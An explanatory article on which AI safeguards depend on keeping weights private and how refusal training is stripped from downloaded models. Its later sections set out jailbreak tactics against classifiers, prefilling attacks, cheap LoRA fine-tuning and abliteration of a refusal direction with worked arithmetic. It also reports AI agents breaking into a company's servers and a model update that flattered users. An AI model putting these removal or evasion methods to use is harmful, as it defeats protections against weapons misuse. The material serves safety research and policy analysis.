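# AI safeguards that depend on API access, and what is left when model weights are published

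## What changes when a model's weights are published?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. A closed model stays on machines that its developer runs or licenses, and users can reach it only as a service. Many of the protections that AI companies describe for their strongest systems depend on the model being closed, so that the company can filter requests, ban users and withdraw a faulty version. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls. The only protections left are those trained into the weights, and anyone with a copy can change the model.

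### Weights and the machines that run them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The weights are the numbers that each layer of this calculation multiplies its input by. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in the autumn of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, according to IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The files contain tables of numbers, with no list of rules to edit and no filter to switch off.

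Under API deployment, the developer runs the model on machines it controls, and users reach it through an application programming interface (API), a channel that one program uses to send requests to another. Each request includes a key that identifies the account. The developer's software can inspect the request and add the developer's own instructions before passing it to the model. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The software can then check the answer before sending it, and the developer can keep a record of the exchange. The user receives only text and has no access to the weights. Any protection in this process that operates outside the model is a server-side safeguard.

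A model performs the same computation on a user's own machine as it does behind an API, but without the safeguards the provider runs around it. The user downloads the files, usually from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and loads them into freely available serving software. The user then decides which instructions precede a request, whether any filter runs and whether anyone keeps a log.

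The largest models need more than a home computer. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, requires at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-center processors in its most compact version and 16 at full precision, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even after quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision), which is too much for a home computer. These requirements keep hobbyists from running such models on their own hardware, but they don't stop companies or governments, and anyone can rent processors. Models small enough for consumer hardware also match the performance of the best systems within a year or less, the research organization Epoch AI reported in August 2025 (*Open-weight models*). People without the hardware can also pay an inference provider, a company that runs other developers' models.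 Their requests then pass through an operator again, though not necessarily the one that made the model.

Open weights differ from open source, a distinction CBS News drew in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code from which programmers build it. The nearest equivalent for a model would include the training code and training data, which produce the weights. With the weights alone, a person can run and alter the model but cannot look up what it learned from or rebuild it from scratch. Open weights can also come with conditions. Amazon's license for Ergo lets users modify and redistribute the model subject to an acceptable use policy, as Business Standard noted in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. The release of the weights is what matters for the safeguards,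 because once the weights are out, secret training data and a strict license do not make the model technically harder to alter.

### What training puts into the weights

Pretraining comes first and consumes most of the text. The developer runs trillions of tokens through the model, and for each one the training software compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next. It then adjusts every weight slightly, in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. Written out, training lowers the loss

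$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. Good prediction demands a great deal of knowledge: to guess the next line of a chemistry text, it helps to have chemistry. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this phase, and that developers find such knowledge hard to remove afterwards.

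Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, and developers fine-tune it into an assistant that answers questions. They may give it example answers to imitate, or they may use reinforcement learning, which involves scoring the model's own answers and making the high-scoring ones more probable. Moonshot produced Kimi K3.1 Pro largely through reinforcement learning, starting from its earlier Kimi K3. Customers also fine-tune models, for instance on a company's own documents. Anyone with the weights, some examples and some computing time can fine-tune a model without the original developer's consent.

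Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The training examples pair such requests with polite refusals, or the scoring rewards refusals, and the weights shift until a refusal becomes the probable continuation. Because this safeguard is built into the weights, every copy of the model has it, and it works on anyone's server as well as on the developer's, as long as nobody changes the weights. But in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights.

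A model's disposition is how it tends to respond to requests, and its capability is what it can do when nothing in its training holds it back. Refusal training changes the disposition but leaves most of what the model learned in pretraining intact, so a person who removes the refusals gains access to that knowledge.

A model can be willing to help with a cyberattack without being able to, or able without being willing. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive tasks that the security firm Irregular gave it, but it completed only three of 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, as The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Moonshot tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability by removing cybersecurity data from its training. On one of the company's internal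 tests, the released model solves 81% of problems, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction, according to Moonshot's own figures, reported by Metro Libre in *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The released model therefore still knows a good deal about the subject. But unlike an answer that a model knows and refuses to give, the knowledge it lacks has to be taught to it, which takes suitable data and skill.

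### What the developer gives up

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over the software around the model and over changes to the model itself. It also can no longer recall the model or see how people use it.

Safeguards in the software around a model are the easiest to remove. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is well worth doing, but a user who controls the machine can choose not to run it. AISI writes that monitoring, classifiers and bans "cannot be universally applied" once the weights are public. Moonshot can still filter what passes through its own API, but not what passes through a copy in someone else's data center.

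The developer of a closed model has some control over how others change it, and loses that control once the weights are published. Some developers sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, and researchers have broken safeguards through those services. But the developer can still inspect the training examples, test the result and refuse to serve it, none of which is possible when people fine-tune their own copies of an open-weight model. Tampering is any change after release to a model's weights or internal activity that alters its behavior. It ranges from abliteration, which deletes the internal signal behind refusals, to fine-tuning that adds a harmful skill the model lacked. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. In their view, a defense can at best make tampering sufficiently onerous, so a built-in safeguard should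 be judged by how much work it takes to remove.

A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could publish a corrected successor, but it could not make anyone switch. Some users want this permanence, and AISI lists having a base that providers cannot change or discontinue as one of the benefits of open weights.

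Developers also lose the ability to see how their model is used once its weights are published. CBS News reported that Anthropic found people had used its closed model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Had the same people run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer would have had no accounts to examine. This makes the other losses worse, because a developer that cannot see misuse does not know what to fix in its next model. Casper and colleagues point out that the scattered use of open models also makes it hard for researchers to study their spread and effects, and so to weigh their drawbacks against their benefits.

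Each of these losses benefits anyone who holds a copy of the weights, including people with good intentions. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked its reverse engineering, so the company used open-weight models instead.

### Who publishes capable weights, and how far they trail

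Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, about a week and a half after opening the model to paying API users. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, and DeepSeek publishes its V4 series. The leading American laboratories mostly offer their best models only through their own services, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also publish weaker open-weight models. Amazon joined them on December 1 with Ergo, saying that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them to their own data. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo scored 65.4 on a software engineering test built from Amazon's own work, compared with 55.3 for GPT-5.5, from the previous generation of closed models, and 85.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, from the current one.

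Broader measures also put the best open-weight models roughly one generation behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a lag of three months. The average lag over several releases is more reliable than the lag of any one model, because individual scores are imprecise. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, for example, with a confidence interval of 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score.

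*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent count, using a different index. It measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because time had passed and no better open model had appeared. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the true lag is longer.

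AISI measured a narrower ability, carrying out cyberattacks. It gave models 70 short single-skill tasks and also had them attack simulated corporate networks, one of which requires 32 successive steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the networks, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also warns that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the jump in cyber capability that two closed models made in April 2026.

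Newer cyber estimates do not show clearly whether the gap is still narrowing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch in October 2026, used a cyber version of Epoch's index and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimated about four months for the same model. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro vary by a similar amount. It matched a closed model five months older on AISI's short tasks, but NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put it eight months behind on a general measure, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The estimates differ by two or three months depending on the test, which is about as large as the trend they would need to detect.

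The tests may also be biased. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on LessWrong, found much the same trend on public benchmarks and on private ones that developers cannot train toward, but the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. The comparison also describes an error in the other direction. Evaluators often run open models through outside providers, and poor service there can make a model look worse than it is. The lag could also grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, cited tighter American export controls and new barriers to learning from closed models' outputs as reasons Chinese developers might slip to nine months behind. This projection concerns Chinese developers rather than open-weight models in general.

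AISI values the lag because it gives defenders a few months to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar abilities circulate without the same safeguards. But a model that trails by half a year can still do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for Firefox that were public but not yet delivered to users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

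## Which safeguards need the developer to run the model?

Companies that serve closed models usually combine several safeguards, because each one lets some misuse through. A filter stops most harmful requests, a review of account history can reveal a user who got past it, and the company can then ban that user or improve the filter. These safeguards require an operator whom the user cannot overrule. For most of them, the operator need not be the developer, since another company that hosts the model could run them. A person who runs the weights on their own hardware has no such operator.

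### Classifiers

A classifier is a smaller AI model that scores text for harmful content while the main model is running. When the score crosses a threshold, the provider's software blocks the request or stops the answer. Anthropic built its "constitutional classifiers" mainly to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the first version. The company wrote a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with synthesizing the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic then used the rules to generate many artificial training examples and trained two classifiers on them. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the answer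 as the model produced it. When a new threat appears, the company can revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded against Claude 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The 86% matters for open weights because it shows how little Claude's trained refusals achieved alone against these attacks, even though nobody had altered the model's weights. The attacks were advanced, so the figure does not describe how Claude responds to harmful requests from ordinary users. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic also invited the public to break the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many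 dangerous questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two further weaknesses. Some attackers scattered fragments of a harmful request through an innocent-looking text and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model answer in code words, so that the output looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the prompt. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between those two lower scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

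Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the output together with the prompt that produced it. To test it, the company paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, using eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if the model answered more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000.

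The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, so the researchers put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final version this first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity. At each token $t$ it computes

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of numbers that the model's layers produce at that token, $W$ and $b$ are learned from examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training averages the scores (before the squeeze) over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token does not condemn a whole answer. The probe costs almost nothing, because the main model has already computed $\psi_t$. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost of a probe at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for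 a separate classifier of four billion parameters.

The probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the larger classifier, and the software then combines the two scores at nearly equal weight. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts against the system, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

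These results come from the company that sells the product, and the counts are small. At the older design's rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one suggests an improvement but doesn't prove it. Experts outside the bounty program also did better than its paid volunteers. They found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, which used two classifiers and no probe, although they needed automated tools and much effort. Cunningham and colleagues do not name these experts, but they thank the UK's AISI, the American CAISI and the research organization FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system. So classifiers can fail even when the developer runs the model and keeps the weights private.

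Classifiers and probes don't require the original developer, however. A classifier needs the prompt and the answer, and a probe also needs the model's internal activity. Any company that hosts an open-weight model has all of these. It could train its own classifier or download a guard model, which is a ready-made classifier that some developers publish.

### Monitoring across conversations

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time misses a project whose parts all look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian group that used Claude to develop surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the group broke the work into small pieces and spread them over later sessions. A team in Yemen designing guided rockets also divided its work so that no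 single session revealed the purpose.

To catch misuse, a provider keeps records of what each account does, searches them for patterns and has investigators follow up. The investigators can also link accounts, for instance through a shared proxy server. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes weeks of fever and pain, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Because the institution behind the request was a military one, Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The platform disguised their location by routing traffic through American servers.

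Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that over 30 days of activity, Anthropic identified about 35 distinct research efforts that might be of concern. Anthropic says it does not know that any of the scientists in its published cases meant harm. Vaccine research and weapons research use much the same experiments, and conversation records rarely show which one a user has in mind.

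Monitoring conflicts with privacy because it requires someone to keep records of conversations. Some business customers have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider does not store their conversations. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a system that would store the records in cloud infrastructure under the customer's sole control. Anthropic says this gives customers the same privacy as zero retention and still prevents abuse. If it works, the provider will not need to hold the records, but it will still need a say in what happens to them.

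### What a ban adds to a filter

A filter that misses many requests can still be effective if the provider bans anyone it catches. As an illustration, suppose that a filter detects 60% of harmful requests, that each detection is independent of the others, and that the first detection ends the account. A user then gets ten harmful requests through undetected with probability

$$0.4^{10} \approx 0.0001,$$

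or about 0.01%. Without the ban, the same filter would only slow the user down, who would need 25 requests on average to get ten past it. On the user's own hardware, with no filter and no account to lose, all ten get through with certainty, and only the model's trained refusals remain.

Both assumptions make the provider's safeguards look more effective than they are. Detections are not independent, because a jailbreak that has got past the filter once will probably get past it again. A ban may also not last, and its effect depends on how hard it is for the user to open a new account. If the user could open one after every detection, the ten requests would again take 25 attempts on average, and the user would lose about 15 accounts.

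Anthropic's biological cases suggest that banned users can easily regain access. In May the company banned every account it had linked to the chikungunya platform and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days. Anthropic reports that within weeks the operator was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The operator also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

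A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, the researcher had to use two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judges that they gave mostly clerical help. The classifiers thus limited what the researcher got from Claude before anyone noticed the account. In another case, a reseller shared one account among more than a dozen customers. One customer used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. A ban could stop the account from being used for another project, but the customer already had the application.

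A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the engineering. The ban had no effect on the finished platform, because it ran on the service's own premises with locally installed models.

### Identity checks and tiered access

A provider that knows who its customers are can make bans last longer and give different customers different versions of a model. On June 9, 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organizations, for use in defending computer systems.

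This arrangement lets defenders use cyber abilities that the public version withholds, and Anthropic can later change what the public version allows. Anthropic says the public can use Fable 5.1 to search software for vulnerabilities but still cannot use it to develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. The company has also set up an access program for biology. If Anthropic published the underlying weights, anyone could run the model without Fable's classifiers, so the tiers would no longer restrict access.

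An identity check establishes who opened an account, which may not be who is using it. Criminals connected to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole companies' API keys from the companies' software vendors. Anthropic found that they used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The key's legitimate owner could have passed any background check. Resellers cause a similar problem because the provider sees many users as one customer. Blocks based on location are even weaker. The bird flu researcher got past one with a rented American server and an email address that revealed nothing.

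A company that hosts an open-weight model can also check identities and reserve the less restricted settings for people it trusts, but it cannot stop someone it has rejected from downloading the same weights.

### Control over the model itself

Classifiers, records and accounts are all separate from the model. A provider that keeps the weights private can also decide how customers change them and which version handles each request.

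A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service trains a copy of the model on examples the customer uploads. Screening those examples is not reliable on its own, since researchers carried out their attacks through such services in several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite. But the new weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can run the fine-tuned model behind the same classifiers and monitoring as any other model, and can delete it.

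A provider can roll back a model because applications request it by name and the provider chooses which weights to run under that name. When OpenAI reversed its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, it could send requests back to the earlier version without users installing anything. A provider needs a saved copy of the old weights and control over the servers to do this. A filter would probably have been a poor remedy in that case, because the updated model was excessively flattering in general. A classifier would have had no forbidden subject to detect, and the fault was in the weights themselves.

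A developer can also suspend a model for everyone. Three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government placed both under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

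The government had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this a minor bypass. In Anthropic's own tests, every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The suspension is therefore better evidence of how fast a provider can withdraw a model than of how dangerous the model was. It also cut off people who were using the model legitimately.

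While the model was offline, Anthropic patched the safeguards around it. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The patch also made the system flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had already chosen to have Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that slipped slightly past the threshold would still not give the user anything dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

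The company has since loosened some of these settings. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. With Fable 5.1, false alarms on cybersecurity fell by 60%. A provider can start with strict settings, watch which requests its classifiers block by mistake and correct the threshold within weeks, whereas a developer that publishes weights has to decide before release how readily the model should refuse.

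These safeguards don't make Fable 5 impossible to jailbreak. Anthropic says full robustness is probably out of reach for any model, and it expects people to find more bypasses. It aims to make them hard to find and to learn of the serious ones before criminals do. Keeping control of the model helps with both, because attackers have to experiment through accounts that the company can monitor and close, and a fix reaches every user at once.

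### What another operator could supply

Trained refusals are part of the published weights, and they work well for the many users who don't modify the model. A business that wants an assistant to answer customers' questions has no reason to remove the refusals and would be embarrassed if they were missing, but the developer didn't have to worry about users like this in the first place.

Published weights do not include the developer's server-side safeguards, but a downstream operator can rebuild most of them. The operator might be an inference provider, or an employer that runs an open-weight model for its staff. It can set its own terms of service and enforce them on everyone who uses its machines. However, a user it turns away can take the same weights to a less careful host, or run them at home if the model is small enough.

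| Safeguard | What it needs | Could a downstream operator supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Every prompt and answer must pass through software that the user cannot switch off | Yes, with its own classifier or a downloaded guard model |
| Probe on internal activity | The model's internal activity during each answer, and a probe trained for that model | Yes, if it has the skill to train one |
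| Monitoring across conversations | Records tied to accounts, and people to investigate them | Yes, but only for traffic on its own service |
| Account bans | Accounts, and a way to recognize people who return | Yes, but the banned user can move to another host |
| Identity checks and tiered access | Reliable information about users, and control over who gets which version | Partly: it can restrict its own service, but not downloads of the same weights |
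| Screening of fine-tuning data | Custody of both the training examples and the resulting weights | Only if it sells fine-tuning and keeps the tuned weights |
| Patching and rollback | Control over which version answers, and a saved earlier version | Yes, for its own users; other copies stay as they are |
| Suspension | Control over every machine that runs the model | No: it can stop serving the model, but other copies keep running |

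## How is refusal training removed from a downloaded model?

A person who has downloaded a model can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, or by abliteration, which deletes the internal signal that leads the model to refuse. Both methods cost very little compared with building a model. Researchers have found that refusal training changes little inside the model, which makes it easy to reverse.

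### A safeguard in the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained chat models with the base models they were built from. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who start by apologizing rarely go on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more probable.

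To find out whether safety training really works this way, the researchers took a set of harmful answers and compared the two models' predictions at every token. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. If $h$ is a harmful answer to a request $x$, and $h_1$ is its first token, the probability that the model gives this answer is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1).$$

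Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The second factor, the chance of continuing once the answer has begun, can stay as high as in the base model. The researchers tested this by writing the start of a harmful answer themselves. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given five tokens of such an answer, and in 57% when given 40.

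Ordinary training does little to correct the weakness. People who write example answers don't write one that starts explaining how to build a bomb and then breaks off to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only answers that the model itself produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could get a low score.

A model's internal activity may still indicate that an answer is harmful, even while the model keeps writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this activity separates harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is strongest when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and much weaker in the tokens of the answer itself. So the information is present deep into the answer, but it seems to affect the choice of the next word mainly near the start.

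### Removal by fine-tuning

Refusal depends heavily on the opening words of a response, so a little further training can undo it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with answers, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions for the first few tokens changed most. It had given compliant openings a very low probability, so its error was largest there, and each update corrected that error first.

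The year before, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) had shown in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that this also works on large models. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 70B on a single graphics processor for less than $200. It was the most capable open-weight model at its release, and Meta had invested heavily in its safety training. The original refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the fine-tuned version refused five. Its score on a broad test of knowledge did not drop (63%, against 62% before).

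The low cost came partly from a technique called low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original weights $W$ alone and trains two much smaller tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, whose product the software adds to the original calculation:

$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

The add-on is a small file that other people can download and attach to their own copy of the model, so only one person has to do the training. Lermen and colleagues did not release theirs. Their model also stopped refusing most requests involving copyright, even though their training examples left that subject out. Fine-tuning appears to weaken refusal in general, so the examples don't have to cover every kind of request.

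Removing safety training has also become faster. *Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that it took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

As the first of two remedies, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on artificial examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal. When they again supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content in 4.5% of cases instead of 57%, and it lost little of its usefulness on ordinary requests. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the safeguard, although it succeeded less often in several cases. Later methods extend the safeguard further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of training that suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard training did, summed over the first 128 tokens,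 and reports that it held up better when harmful openings were supplied.

The paper's other remedy was to add a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the model's predictions for the first five tokens of a response close to those of the original model. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time with the penalty and 88.9% of the time without it. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could apply this penalty to its customers' training runs. The penalty doesn't protect published weights, because anyone who fine-tunes them can leave it out.

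### The refusal direction

Abliteration requires no harmful answers and no training. It grew out of research into how models refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of internal activity that Anthropic's probes score. A layer produces thousands of numbers at each token, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

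The researchers ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activity $h$ over each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$d = \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}}), \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

Averaging reduces the effect of any one request's subject, and subtracting the averages removes what the harmful and harmless requests have in common. The difference points from harmless toward harmful, and dividing it by its length gives a direction $r$ of length one. The researchers computed a candidate at each layer and at several token positions, then kept the one that controlled refusals best with the fewest side effects.

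To delete the direction, they subtracted from the activity whatever part of it lay along $r$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r.$$

The product $h \cdot r$ measures how far the activity extends in that direction. Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, $h = (3, 4)$, and the refusal direction were $r = (0, 1)$. Then $h \cdot r = 3 \times 0 + 4 \times 1 = 4$, and

$$h' = (3, 4) - 4 \times (0, 1) = (3, 0).$$

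The first number is unchanged, and the second, which carried the refusal signal, is now zero. In a real model the refusal direction involves many numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

Someone could apply this subtraction at every layer each time the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that a one-time edit to the weights has exactly the same effect, because it stops every layer from producing any activity along $r$. The edited model is an ordinary set of files that runs in standard software. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

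"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Unaltered, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Deleting one direction from their internal activations sharply reduced the refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two experiments show that the models needed this direction in order to refuse and that it was enough to make them refuse.

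On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, three altered models from Alibaba's Qwen family complied with 78% to 84%, compared with 7% to 9.5% before the edit. The results for the Llama 2 models depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The altered 7-billion-parameter version complied with 22.6% of requests with Meta's default safety prompt and 79.9% without it. The higher figure is more relevant to published weights because anyone running a model on their own hardware can omit the prompt.

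The edit did little damage to general ability. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, and the researchers suspect that these topics are close to what the models had learned to refuse.

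Arditi and colleagues say they don't know what their direction represents. The name "refusal" describes its effect, but the direction could represent harm or danger. Zhao and colleagues (2025), cited in *Minionese* (2026), later found separate directions for recognizing that a request is harmful and for refusing it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still internally represents the request as harmful.

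### One direction or several

Later researchers have disputed the claim, made in the title of Arditi and colleagues' study, that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched directly for directions, instead of relying on averages. They looked for directions that make a model answer harmful requests when deleted and refuse harmless ones when added, and they penalized changes to its ordinary answers. They found cones of such directions, in which basic directions mixed in any positive proportions still control refusal. Some directions also worked independently, so deleting one did not change another's effect.

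Deleting the direction found by searching also had a smaller side effect. It lowered the TruthfulQA score of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 61.1 to 56.7, while deleting the direction found by averaging lowered it to 52.8.

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, for example because a request is incomplete or exceeds their abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed considerably, with similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet pushing a model along any of them had almost the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

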